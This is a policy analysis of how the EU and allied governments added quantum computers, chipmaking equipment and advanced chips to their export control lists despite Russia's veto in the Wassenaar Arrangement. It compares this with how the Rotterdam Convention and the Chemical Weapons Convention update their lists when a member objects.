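The EU's single market weakens national lists because a product controlled by one member state can leave the EU through another. The white paper gives the example of an exporter in Spain whose product needs a Spanish license to leave the EU. The exporter can sell the product freely to a customer in another member state, and if that state has no matching control, the customer can legally send it outside the EU.

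Article 10 was meant to close such gaps, but it let each government decide whether to copy a neighbor's control. Some governments had no power under national law to adopt such controls publicly. Most were using or planned to use the compilation for "catch-all" controls, under which officials tell a particular exporter that a particular sale needs a license. These notices are usually private, so nobody could look up which controls applied in which country. Another exporter of the same product might receive no notice.

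The country that wrote the original list also received little information about how other member states used it. They had to report when they refused an export on the basis of the list, but not when they approved one or had no control at all. Spain therefore could not tell whether its quantum controls were working in the rest of the EU.

A government also did not have to consult anyone before adopting a list, even though the list could affect the whole EU. The Commission would have to defend a Dutch control if China challenged it at the World Trade Organization.

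The Commission's criticisms served its own interests, since its remedy was a larger role for Brussels. Valdis Dombrovskis, then its trade chief, argued for a single set of EU controls because goods could move freely from a country that controlled them to one that did not. But industry had similar complaints. The Confederation of Finnish Industries said the difficulty of adding items in Wassenaar had led to a growing number of uncoordinated national decisions within the EU.

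### Two routes to a common list

The white paper proposed adding to Annex I the items that Russia and others had blocked but that EU governments had supported in the regimes. It described two ways of doing so.

The EU had two ways to add the blocked items to its own list. Ordinary legislation, which the Parliament and the Council would have to pass jointly, was legally safe but likely to be slow. The other option was a delegated act, which the Commission said it could consider if member states could confirm that they had made international commitments to control the items. In January 2024 they could not yet do so.

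Governments discussed the paper that May. According to CSIS, the Council called for further analysis of an act that would allow the "temporary introduction of new items" to the list. The Commission also planned a recommendation that governments show one another their draft national lists before adopting them. That would have made the national lists more consistent, but each control would still have applied only in the country that adopted it.

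### The declaration of 23 May 2025

On 23 May 2025, the member states gave the Commission the confirmation it needed that they had "all accepted, also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement," commitments to control additional items, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

The Commission sent the documents to the Parliament and the Council on 5 June, consulted national experts on 12 June and adopted the new list on 8 September. After the two-month objection period, the regulation was published in the Official Journal on 14 November and took effect the next day. The published text, the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025), is 251 pages long because the Commission replaced the whole annex instead of amending individual entries.

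Hogan Lovells notes that this was the first update to include emerging technologies that the regimes had not agreed on. The items have numbers in a "500 series", which resembles the American series with a 5 in place of the 9:

| Item | US number | EU number |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 4A906 | 4A506 |
| Cryogenic wafer probers, which test chips at very low temperatures | 3B904 | 3B504 |
| Certain layered semiconductor materials | 3C907 | 3C507 |
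| Certain silicon and germanium materials | 3C909 | 3C509 |

Matching entry numbers help an exporter find the corresponding entry on another country's list, although the thresholds may differ. Not all the numbers match, however. The United States kept much of its chipmaking equipment in the older entry 3B001, while the EU created 3B501. CM Trade Law's *European Commission revises dual use list* (2025) says that 3B501 includes extreme ultraviolet lithography, dry etching and deposition equipment.

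The same public control took effect in all 27 member states on the same day. A Spanish company could no longer avoid a license for a quantum computer by selling it through another EU country. The change also gave the United States a reason to extend its exception to EU countries that had never written a national list, but the bureau still had to recognize their controls.

### Is the legal reasoning sound?

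The Commission's case depends on the word "members". Article 17(1) refers to commitments that governments have accepted as members of a regime, and does not say that the regime itself must have adopted them. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission therefore reads the article as covering commitments that governments made as Wassenaar members, even though the items "have not yet been added" to the Wassenaar list.

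Wassenaar's rules offer this reading some support, because they let members control more than the common lists require. The reading also fits the regulation's aim, which is for all EU countries to carry out their export control commitments in the same way. Having 27 separate versions of a shared commitment would defeat that aim.

But the phrase "as members" has to exclude some commitments. If any promise by a group of members counted, EU governments could create the condition for a delegated act whenever they agreed among themselves, and Article 17(1) would hardly limit what the Commission may add to the list. For decades, a Wassenaar commitment on an item had meant an entry that all the participating states had accepted, and here at least one reportedly refused. The memorandum does not say to whom the governments made their commitments or reproduce the text of those commitments.

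Cyprus makes the wording more awkward because it is the one EU country outside Wassenaar, so it could not have accepted anything as a member. The Commission may have included the word "also" for this reason, since it suggests that governments accepted the commitments in some other capacity as well. Cyprus has long had to apply Wassenaar decisions through Annex I without a vote on them, but in this case there was no Wassenaar decision to apply.

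Because the Commission used a delegated act, the Parliament could only accept or reject the whole annex, including the routine updates that exporters and customs officers needed. Under ordinary legislation, it could have amended individual entries. Neither the Parliament nor the Council stopped the act, which makes it harder to argue that the Commission had taken power from them, but only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 17(1) means.

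A case could arise if a member state refuses an exporter a license for a 500-series item or prosecutes an exporter for shipping one without a license. *Leifer* began as a criminal case against three people. If the exporter won, the EU would lose its uniform control on the disputed items, but governments could still fall back on the weaker system of national lists under Article 9.

The Commission stressed that *all* member states had accepted the commitments. If the new route legally requires this, it replaces a veto for each of Wassenaar's 42 members with one for each of the EU's 27. Russia would no longer have a veto, but a single EU government with a valuable exporter could still hold up an entry. Ordinary legislation is slower but may be harder to block, because the Council normally decides trade laws by qualified majority, which means 15 of the 27 states representing at least 65 percent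 of the EU's population.

Article 17(1) uses the term "Member States" without the word "all", so the Commission might argue that a large majority is enough, though it did not have to make that argument in 2025.

### The updates of autumn 2026

The Commission used the same reasoning again a year later, in changes announced on 14 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that they combined three regimes' decisions from 2025 with further commitments by EU governments within Wassenaar. No objection stopped this update either. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a maker of export software, reports that Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 appeared in the Official Journal on 19 November and became binding throughout the EU the next day.

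The update expanded the chipmaking entry, 3B501, to cover more equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for extreme ultraviolet lithography and its masks, and for cleaning single wafers. It also added integrated circuits to 3A501. The Brussels Times describes some of these as advanced computing chips with one or more digital processing units. The EU now has its own entries for a class of chips that the United States began to control alone in October 2022.

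Other additions included rotary encoders, which measure the angle of a turning shaft, and equipment for 3D printing with energetic materials such as explosives and propellants. Wassenaar's members may have agreed on some of the new controls in the usual way. For example, they updated their entry on ceramic composites in December 2025, and the EU's new list includes a high-temperature ceramic composite.

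By 2026 the European Commission was describing the new practice as routine. In a report on its use of delegated powers, it counted seven updates of the dual-use list between September 2021 and December 2025. It said the updates kept the list in line with the regimes' decisions and with commitments that member states had made, as Wassenaar members, "to control additional items uniformly".

Britain has done something similar with fewer legal difficulties. According to the trade consultancy Strong & Herd's *NTE 2025/30 Export Controls*, the British controls of 2024 were three entries, PL9013 to PL9015, on a separate national schedule. Regulations that took effect on 16 December 2025 removed them and put entries with the EU's 500-series numbers on the main British list. British and French exporters of quantum computers can now use the same entry number.

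Britain next updated its controls in the autumn of 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) gave companies advance warning on 23 October. Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, to take effect on 1 December, according to the updated notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). The regulations carry out the regimes' 2025 decisions and separately revise controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialized materials. The government attributes this second group to Britain's "wider international commitments". It does not claim that it made those commitments as a member of Wassenaar, and Britain has no equivalent of the EU's Article 17(1) that would require it to have done so.

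Small differences in timing remain, even within the United Kingdom. Northern Ireland follows the EU's list, so the 2026 changes took effect there on 20 November, eleven days before the date set for Great Britain. In 2025 the gap was a month.

The common EU list has not replaced national ones. In July 2026 the Commission published another compilation of national lists, which works in the same way as the first, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). A member state can still control an item before the other 26 are ready, and the others can still decline to copy it. The Commission has also opened a public consultation on the whole Dual-Use Regulation, which could lead it to propose giving the EU a clearer power to list items without a regime's decision.

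## How well has the substitute worked?

By November 2025 at least 36 of Wassenaar's 42 members required a license to export advanced quantum computers, although Russia had kept the machines off the common list. This took one to two years longer than an ordinary Wassenaar decision, and exporters still face some entries that differ from country to country. The bigger doubt is whether the allies' controls will last. The United States has lost patience with consulting its allies and has used some of its own controls in bargaining with China. China, in turn, has put controls on minerals that the allies need.

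### How long did it take?

Wassenaar's members reached no decision on quantum technology at the plenary that ended on 1 December 2022. Spain then acted alone, with a national list that took effect on 7 June 2023, according to the University of Liège's European Studies Unit's *A new configuration of strategic trade control regimes?* (2024).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), a table that American exporters use, is the best record of what happened next. It shows when the bureau recognized each country's controls as equivalent to its own. For quantum computers, it lists seven countries on 6 September 2024, when the American rule took effect, ten by 17 September and fourteen by 2 December. Including the United States, that makes eight governments 21 months after the 2022 plenary and fifteen after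 two years.

The bureau quickly recognized Japan's new controls. They took effect on 9 September, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan updates Listed Controlled Items to include sensitive items*, and recognition followed eight days later.

The EU's common list followed in November 2025, almost three years after the 2022 plenary. The EU had taken about eleven months to publish the changes Wassenaar agreed in 2023. At that pace, if the members had agreed on quantum computers in December 2022, the whole EU could have controlled them by late 2023, two years earlier than it did. But the members might have needed another year of technical work even without Russia, as Brockmann expected at the time. In that case, they would have agreed at the 2023 plenary, and the delay was about one year.

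### Which suppliers have joined?

EU countries account for 26 of the 36 members. The other ten are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, Norway, New Zealand, South Korea, India and Switzerland. The remaining Wassenaar members are Argentina, Mexico, Russia, South Africa, Turkey and Ukraine, none of which is a leading exporter of quantum computers.

Five suppliers outside the original group of allies are a harder test, because the United States had recognized none of them by December 2024:

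| | In Wassenaar? | Position on the blocked items |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | 21 items added on 28 February 2025 |
| India | Yes | New list category in force since 23 October 2025 |
| Taiwan | No | List covering 18 more items in force since 11 February 2026 |
| Israel | No | Draft law of March 2026 would allow national entries |
| Turkey | Yes | No public sign of adoption |

South Korea had a legal problem much like the EU's. Daum's *US' new export controls to have little impact on Korean businesses* explains that the country did not qualify for the American exception in September 2024 because its Foreign Trade Act did not let the government control items that the regimes had not agreed on. That December the trade ministry nevertheless proposed controls on quantum computers, cryogenic cooling systems and 3D printing. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Export controls on 21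 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers*, the ministry justified the items by pointing to discussions within the regimes and to the many countries that already had similar controls. It apparently considered discussion in Vienna enough, even without a decision there. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade measures, records the decree as published on 28 February 2025.

India is the most surprising case, since it has not joined the sanctions against Russia and had no alliance obligation to follow the United States. *SCOMET Update* (Majumder and Srivastava, 2025) describes a new Category 7 on the Indian control list, which covers quantum computers, cryogenic coolers, fast AI chips, lithography and etching equipment, and metal 3D printers. The allies had adopted controls on few items beyond these. Category 7 took effect three weeks before the EU's common list. The Directorate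 General of Foreign Trade's *Notification No. 31/2025-26* (2025) describes the whole update as "in line with multilateral export control regimes", although no regime had agreed on controls for much of Category 7.

In November 2025 Taiwan's economics ministry announced additions to its control list covering 3D printing, chipmaking equipment and quantum computers (Taipei Times, 2025). The revised list took effect in February 2026 (Global Trade Alert, *Chinese Taipei*). That same month Taiwan signed a trade agreement with the United States in which it promised further rules against the diversion of advanced semiconductors, machine tools and computing items (Thompson Hine, *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, 2026). American trade pressure may therefore have helped, though Taiwan had proposed the list before it signed the agreement.

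Israel is the clearest gap among the advanced economies. Its controls rest on orders from 2004 and 2006 that follow the regimes' lists. Shibolet's *Israel’s Proposed New Dual-Use Export Control Law* (2026), a law firm's client alert, says the draft law would let a minister add items independently, partly because technology moves faster than Wassenaar. New entries might not achieve much at first, because Israel's own export control agency estimates that most dual-use exports may already be leaving the country without the required licenses.

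Turkey controls everything on the regimes' lists, as Global Sanctions notes, but those lists are exactly where the blocked items are missing.

China is a much larger gap than any of these. It makes semiconductors and components for quantum computers, and no agreement among the allies controls what it sells. The allies rely instead on controlling parts that few companies make. European suppliers are especially strong in the technologies that quantum computers depend on, according to an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, as summarized in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026). Such controls work only until Chinese companies can make the parts themselves.

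### How uniform are the entries?

The quantum computer entry is close to a common standard. Nguyen (2025), a legal scholar, calls the controls in a long list of Western countries "virtually identical". The entry combines the number of working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, with the error rate of a standard operation on two of them. In the American version, a machine with 34 qubits needs a license only if it makes at most one error in 10,000 such operations, while a machine with 2,000 qubits needs one whatever its error rate. Nguyen doubts that these numbers have much to do with what the machines can do, and attributes them more to stories about the machines' future power. So governments can agree on a threshold without having good grounds for it.

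Other items had much patchier coverage. The American table gives these totals for 2 December 2024:

| Item | Countries recognized, besides the US |
|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 14 |
| Scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips | 14 |
| Technology for gate-all-around transistors | 13 |
| Cryogenic cooling systems | 6 |
| Cryogenic wafer probers | 6 |
| Metal 3D-printing equipment | 5 |

Only Italy, Britain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands matched every item. Spain qualified for quantum computers but not for the separate entry on their software, so an American company could ship the computer there under the exception but still need a license for its software. The EU's common list has since removed many of these differences within Europe.

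South Korea and the United States both control AI chips, but their rules cover different chips. Until at least the summer of 2026, South Korea controlled a chip only if it had both a TPP of 6,000 or more and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second or more. That test still did not cover Nvidia's H800 after the United States dropped its own connection-speed condition in October 2023. In July 2026 the Korean government proposed to drop the condition too, from 1 September, according to BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026). The proposal kept the TPP threshold at 6,000, while the American threshold is 4,800. If both governments calculate TPP in the same way, Nvidia's A100, at 4,992, needs a license under the American entry but not under the Korean one.

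Countries with identical control lists can also apply them under different laws. Some EU countries require a license for an unlisted item if the exporter merely suspects a forbidden use, such as work on chemical weapons. Italy, Austria and Sweden have this rule, while Germany, France and the Netherlands do not, according to a table in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

Exporters have also had to wait for licenses. In February 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped processing many applications without telling exporters, as The Korea Times (2025) reported. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) traces the resulting backlog to a political appointee who wanted to examine many of the applications himself. The bureau stopped and restarted processing several more times that year. These delays affected newly listed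 items such as quantum computers, along with many other exports.

There seem to be no public figures on how long licenses for the new items take, or on what the controls cost smaller firms. QuIC, a European association of quantum companies, asked the EU in 2026 to speed up licensing and to add South Korea to the friendly countries that exporters can supply under a general license. Ivezic points out in *Quantum Export Controls* (2026) that QuIC's paper gives no data on waiting times. Small firms probably bear more of the burden, because a company with one product and no compliance department still has to find out which version of an entry applies to each sale. American officials have also become harder to reach. Lawyers told Export Compliance Daily that they struggled to get guidance by phone or email (*BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns*, 2025).

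The only useful estimate of workload is for the Israeli government, whose agency expects its draft law to at least double the number of license applications and has asked for 25 more staff.

### The United States pulls back

On 27 March 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told his staff that the bureau would move away from Wassenaar and from its talks with the EU, according to a recording of the meeting described in Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* (2025). Kessler put the American technological lead over China at 18 to 36 months and said he would not spend 12 of those months in structured talks. He said Washington would decide which controls it wanted from its allies and then "go and get it". A month earlier he had told the Senate that diplomacy was an important part of effective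 export controls.

Accounts differ on how strict the travel limits were. At the meeting, an official said that the bureau had recently paused approvals for staff to travel to Wassenaar and the other regimes. Kessler answered that he was reviewing whether the trips were worth the money and had not formally rejected any. SIPRI later described this as a reported restriction on travel to Wassenaar meetings, along with a sharp cut in staff contacts with foreign governments. The recording supports a pause rather than a ban, though specialists who cannot get trips approved miss the meetings in either case.

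Democrats in Congress objected within days. Export Compliance Daily's *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls* (2025) quotes Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calling for more cooperation with partners rather than less.

India, the EU and Taiwan still brought their mirrored lists into force after Kessler's speech. Some of that work had begun before the speech, but none of these governments abandoned it when the United States lost interest. Once a control is in national law, it stays in force until that government repeals it, regardless of US policy.

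American policy toward China has been less stable. SIPRI's Bromley and Maletta write that the Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade negotiations. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. China announced sweeping controls on rare earths in October, and in November the two governments suspended both measures for a year as part of a trade truce. The bureau has since extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Tech Export Committee Schedules April Meeting with Public Session*.

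This bargaining concerned blacklists and, for the H200, licensing policy, and it did not change the quantum entries. But an ally that refuses a sale to China for security reasons has to defend the refusal at home, which is harder if Washington might trade away a similar restriction the next month.

### China's answer

China has been extending its own control list since 2023, mainly to critical minerals and the technology for processing them. It announced controls on gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, on 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its order on chipmaking equipment. Experts who met that October for the University of Liège's European Studies Unit listed a backlash from adversaries as one drawback of small, sector-specific groups like that of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

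China imposed later controls for other reasons. According to SIPRI, it used them to respond to American tariffs, to punish Japan for its prime minister's remarks on Taiwan, and to restrict European companies over arms sales to Taiwan. The restrictions on European companies came a day after the EU sanctioned Chinese companies for supplying Russia's arms industry. China sometimes imposed a control suddenly and withdrew it soon afterward. License applications also gave Chinese officials a detailed picture of which foreign companies depend on Chinese materials.

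Not all of this resulted from going around Wassenaar. China was reacting mostly to American chip controls, tariffs and disputes over Taiwan, none of which Wassenaar could have prevented. A Wassenaar decision doesn't protect anyone from retaliation either. But China can now put pressure on individual allies, and each of them has to decide whether the next American request is worth a shortage of minerals.

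### Are the allies rebuilding CoCom?

China's foreign ministry said in 2022 that "certain countries" were trying to remodel the existing regimes into a new CoCom. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a 2026 article that Malaysia's The Star took from the South China Morning Post, quotes the statement.

China has taken a related complaint to the UN General Assembly three times. Its resolutions on "peaceful uses" hold that export controls unduly restrict civilian trade in technology. They won 78 votes in 2021, 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024, according to SIPRI (2024). (*Multilateral export controls*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, gives 88 for 2022.) The 2024 text criticizes the controls more harshly, saying that they are increasing and include coercive measures that violate international law. But it asks only that the regimes be inclusive "in line with their respective mandates", whereas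 in 2022 the Assembly wanted them open to all states.

Among Wassenaar's members, Russia and South Africa voted for all three resolutions, India and Mexico abstained, and Argentina moved from abstaining to voting against. The resolutions are not binding, and SIPRI found few signs that they had affected the regimes' work. The resolutions could still matter if they made developing countries less willing to copy the regimes' control lists.

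Supporters of the controls answer that the new entries apply to every destination and that experts first discussed them in Wassenaar. Both points are true of the controls on quantum computers. The American rule required a license even for Canada, and the EU's entries name no country. But exceptions and general licenses let most trade among allies proceed without individual licenses, so the delays and refusals fall on everyone else. The defense fails for American chip controls, which single out China by name or through a list of embargoed countries.

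Western governments also deny that export controls hold back development. They cite studies finding that countries that adopt controls trade more in high technology. This is weak evidence, because countries that already trade heavily in high technology have more reason to adopt controls.

Today's allied controls only partly resemble CoCom. CoCom's members chose a common adversary, as the United States has done with chips, but no ally today can veto another's exports, as CoCom members could. The MATCH Act would make the controls more like CoCom's by pressing allies to refuse licenses they might otherwise have granted.

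China's complaint about exclusion depends partly on whether it ever tried to join, and the sources conflict. SIPRI writes that China applied in the 2000s to Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the missile regime, that the applications stalled over its proliferation record, and that members could now review them. A diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post that China had "never actually applied" to Wassenaar. Both accounts could stem from the five rounds of talks China held with Wassenaar, the last in 2008, which some people may remember as an application. China did formally apply to the missile regime in 2004, without success. It may have wanted to join Wassenaar even if it never applied, since any member could have blocked its admission.

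### Do the allies still need Wassenaar?

SIPRI argued in June 2026 that the regimes give governments a place to discuss controls before adopting them at home, and have decades of experience in evaluating technologies and sharing information about them. Controls adopted outside the regimes do not draw on that experience.

The lists offer some support. In July 2026 South Korea proposed to renumber its chip entries as 3A501 and its chipmaking entries as 3B501, and to add equipment for depositing ruthenium. Two months later the EU announced an update that expanded entries with the same numbers and also covered ruthenium. South Korea and the EU very likely worked from a common draft. Seoul cited coordination among the regimes, and the Commission cited commitments within Wassenaar. The talks are confidential, so the draft could also have come from a few delegations meeting separately.

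Even the controls that draw least on Wassenaar borrow something from it. The Dutch order on immersion scanners, for example, kept Wassenaar's formula and changed one constant. The main counterexample is TPP, which American officials devised for a purely American rule and other governments then copied. A capable government can evidently write a technical definition without a standing forum, although this one needed a major correction after a year.

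SIPRI's argument also assumes that technical experts will keep attending Wassenaar's meetings. American experts wrote ten of the fifteen proposals that Wassenaar's specialists agreed on in spring 2009. If the United States sends fewer experts, the allies will be relying on text drafted with less help from Wassenaar's most productive drafter.

Drafting control lists is probably the easiest of Wassenaar's functions to replace. The Elcano Royal Institute proposes a standing mechanism in which like-minded suppliers such as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Australia would update control lists alongside the existing regimes. Such a group could write an entry on quantum computers without Russia's consent.

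The legal references would be much harder to replace. The EU can add items to its list by delegated act because its members made commitments as members of Wassenaar. Israel's draft law includes the Wassenaar list as part of its own. If the Arrangement closed, these laws would refer to a list that nobody updated, and some governments would need new legislation before they could control anything new. Members would also lose the routine exchange of refusals and good practice, which the University of Liège's European Studies Unit says carried on normally while the lists were stuck.

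Governments that would never join an American-led group also use the lists. China's justice ministry said in 2024 that some of the dual-use items China controls, including drones, came from the Wassenaar list. India could tell a domestic audience that its Category 7 conformed to regimes it belongs to, which would have been harder to say of a list written by the United States and its allies.

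## How do other international bodies update technical lists when a member objects?

Under the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals, a single country can keep a substance off the list indefinitely, as Russia can in Wassenaar. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one objection only moves the decision to a conference that can vote. Members can also outvote an objector under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, under the UN drug conventions and at the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Members of most of these bodies still prefer consensus, and several of the bodies rarely or never hold a vote.

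| | Who proposes | What it takes | Without agreement | Can a member opt out? | Time for a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam Convention, list of chemicals | An expert committee, acting on notices from governments | Consensus | The chemical stays off the list and returns at the next conference | No | In force about 5 months after the decision; conferences about every 2 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, schedules | Any member | No objection within 90 days; after an objection, consensus or two-thirds of those voting | The next conference decides | No | About a year if nobody objects; 20 months for Novichok agents |
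| Montreal Protocol, phase-out dates | Any member | Consensus or, as a last resort, two-thirds, with majorities of both developing and developed countries | The old dates stand | No | 6 months' notice, then about 6 to 8 months after the decision |
| 1961 drug convention, schedules | Any member or the World Health Organization (WHO) | Simple majority of those voting in a 53-member commission | The substance stays where it was | No | In force once governments are notified; 23 months from advice to vote for cannabis |
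| IMO, technical rules on ship pollution | Any member | Two-thirds of those voting, then no objection from a third of members or from half the world's tonnage | The old rule stands | Yes, by objecting in time | At least 16 months after adoption |

### Asbestos and the Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention has 167 parties. When they list a chemical in its Annex III, importing countries get information about the hazards and decide whether to accept shipments, and exporting countries must respect their decisions. The listing itself doesn't ban the chemical. A chemical usually reaches the agenda after governments in two different regions have restricted it. A committee of government-appointed experts checks the evidence against the treaty's criteria and makes a recommendation. The conference of all the parties must then agree by consensus to list the chemical.

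Allan, Dubrova and colleagues (2025) report in *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* that the parties to the Rotterdam Convention have agreed since 2006 that chrysotile, or white asbestos, meets the criteria for listing, but have failed to list it. The objecting countries have changed. Canada, Ukraine, Russia, Kyrgyzstan, India, Iran and Peru objected in 2006. Five years later a UN spokesman named Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to Insurance Journal (2011). The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* lists Zimbabwe among the objectors, and Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances* includes Syria.

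At the latest conference, in May 2025, 33 countries, now including Iran, and the EU spoke in favor of listing. Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, India, Laos and Belarus, which had only just joined the convention, opposed it, and Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. Supporters can't win over the objectors one at a time, because all of them must give way at the same conference and a new member can replace an objector that has changed its mind.

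Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile was harmful. According to Chemistry World, the WHO holds that the fibers cause several cancers and that every country should ban them. Laos, Belarus, India and Kyrgyzstan were more candid and cited their economies.

Other countries do the same for other products. In 2025, Argentina supported listing chrysotile but opposed listing the fungicide iprodione and the weedkiller paraquat. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) concludes that countries that produce the remaining chemicals do nearly all of the blocking. The conference considered ten chemicals and listed two.

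Those two pesticides, carbosulfan and fenthion, show that consensus can eventually work, even after about ten years of deadlock. The countries that had objected to listing fenthion used it against the quelea, a bird that destroys grain crops in Africa, and said they had no substitute. The secretariat had recently held a webinar on other ways to control the birds, and one observer wondered whether such help had changed the objectors' minds. It is harder to offer an alternative to a region that depends on a mine.

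### Three attempts to allow a vote

The Rotterdam Convention's *Amendments* page explains that parties can amend the treaty itself by a three-fourths vote if all efforts at consensus fail. They can't add a pesticide to Annex III that way, so reformers have tried to amend the treaty by vote to allow voting on these additions too.

In 2016, twelve African countries proposed changing the article of the Rotterdam Convention that governs its annexes. The parties did not finish discussing the proposal in 2017, and the sponsors withdrew it in 2019, according to the convention's *Proposed amendments* page. The 2019 conference did vote to adopt a new annex on compliance, which ended 15 years of negotiation, according to a factsheet by the Pacific environment organization SPREP.

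The most serious attempt came in May 2023, when Switzerland, Australia and 12 other countries proposed a second list, Annex VIII, for chemicals that the experts had recommended but the conference couldn't agree on. Parties that had ratified the change could have added chemicals to the new list by a three-fourths vote, and the list would have bound only those parties. The objectors could have kept trading chrysotile with each other and with any other country that stayed out.

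Opponents replied that having two lists would cause confusion and that the plan was unlawful. China argued that the proposal would in effect change Annex III, and that any such change required consensus. Russia and Saudi Arabia said the sponsors had rewritten the text so much that the six-month notice period had to start again.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) reports that when the president of the conference ruled that a vote could go ahead, Russia appealed and demanded a secret ballot on the appeal. The president won with 90 of 141 votes. Russia appealed again because nobody had translated the revised text into all the UN languages, and the president won with 95 votes. The vote on the proposal itself came at the end of the six-hour dispute. The proposal got 92 of 132 votes, or 70 percent, but needed 99 to pass.

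India pointed out that the 40 countries that were outvoted in that count, but still prevailed, held more than half the world's population. This is a fair point about one-country-one-vote rules, but the same countries weaken it by also defending a rule that lets Kyrgyzstan alone stop a listing.

Even if the parties had voted for the amendment, it would not have taken effect quickly. Three-fourths of them would then have had to ratify it, according to a Rotterdam Convention brochure (2023).

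By 2025 the reformers had scaled back their proposals. The conference adopted a decision on training for the expert committee and on gathering information. It again postponed a dispute over the general voting rule in its own procedures, which has been in brackets, meaning not agreed, from the start. Kazakhstan proposed closing any agenda item that three conferences had failed to resolve. This would have let objectors permanently block a proposal by holding out for three meetings. HEJSupport's *Outcomes of the Triple Conference of the Parties to the Chemical Conventions*, an advocacy group's account, illustrates the effect with chrysotile. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate.

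### How Novichok agents got onto the chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any use of a toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on a list. Its three schedules list the chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 is the strictest.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* sets up two routes for changes. An amendment to the treaty proper fails if a single member votes against it. Technical changes to the annexes follow a simplified procedure, and the article puts all changes to the chemical schedules on this route:

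1. A member sends its proposal to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. All members then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands.
4. If anyone objects, the full conference decides at its next session.
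5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies the members, unless they choose another period.

Under Article VIII, as quoted on Lewik's page *The Conference of the States Parties*, the conference first tries for consensus. If that fails, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries again. If there is still no consensus, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

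Nobody successfully used the procedure for changing the schedules in the treaty's first 22 years. In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain accused Russia, which denied it. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichoks, but the schedules didn't list them. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) recounts that Western governments knew about them when they negotiated the treaty but kept quiet to protect their sources and avoid advertising a new weapon.

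The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two large families of Novichoks to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018 (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). Six weeks later Russia submitted a rival proposal with five groups of chemicals. Two overlapped with the Western list, one was a further Novichok, and another consisted of carbamates, nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War. Many governments doubted that the fifth group met the criteria for Schedule 1.

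The Council recommended the Western proposal in January 2019 and rejected the Russian one in February. In April, Russia objected to the first decision, calling the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" (Sanders-Zakre, *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*, 2019). Burundi objected to the second that month, according to Richard Guthrie's daily conference reports for the CWC Coalition, a network of campaign groups (*The 24th Conference of States Parties*, 2019).

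Russia's objection would have ended the matter in Wassenaar, but at the OPCW it sent both proposals to the November conference, where Russia had one vote out of 193. Russia offered to merge the two texts. The three Western sponsors refused and insisted the conference decide on each separately. In September Russia dropped its fifth group, and the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that Russia's revised text took account of the criticism and of talks with the sponsors.

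On 27 November the chair put both proposals to the conference together. Nobody asked to speak, and the members adopted them by consensus, according to the CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). The changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

I think the outcome was mostly due to the voting rule. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Russia changed its text once it recognized that the fifth group would not win support. That lack of support matters only in a body where it can defeat one member's proposal without also defeating everyone else's. The sponsors' refusal to merge the texts also makes more sense if they expected to win a vote.

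But Russia had other reasons to give way. It denied ever having made Novichoks, so it could hardly argue for keeping them off the list. There were also no commercial sales to protect. In return for its consent, Russia got agents from an American research program added to the schedules. And because the treaty already banned the use of any poison as a weapon, Russia was conceding only declarations and inspections.

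### The Montreal Protocol's unused vote

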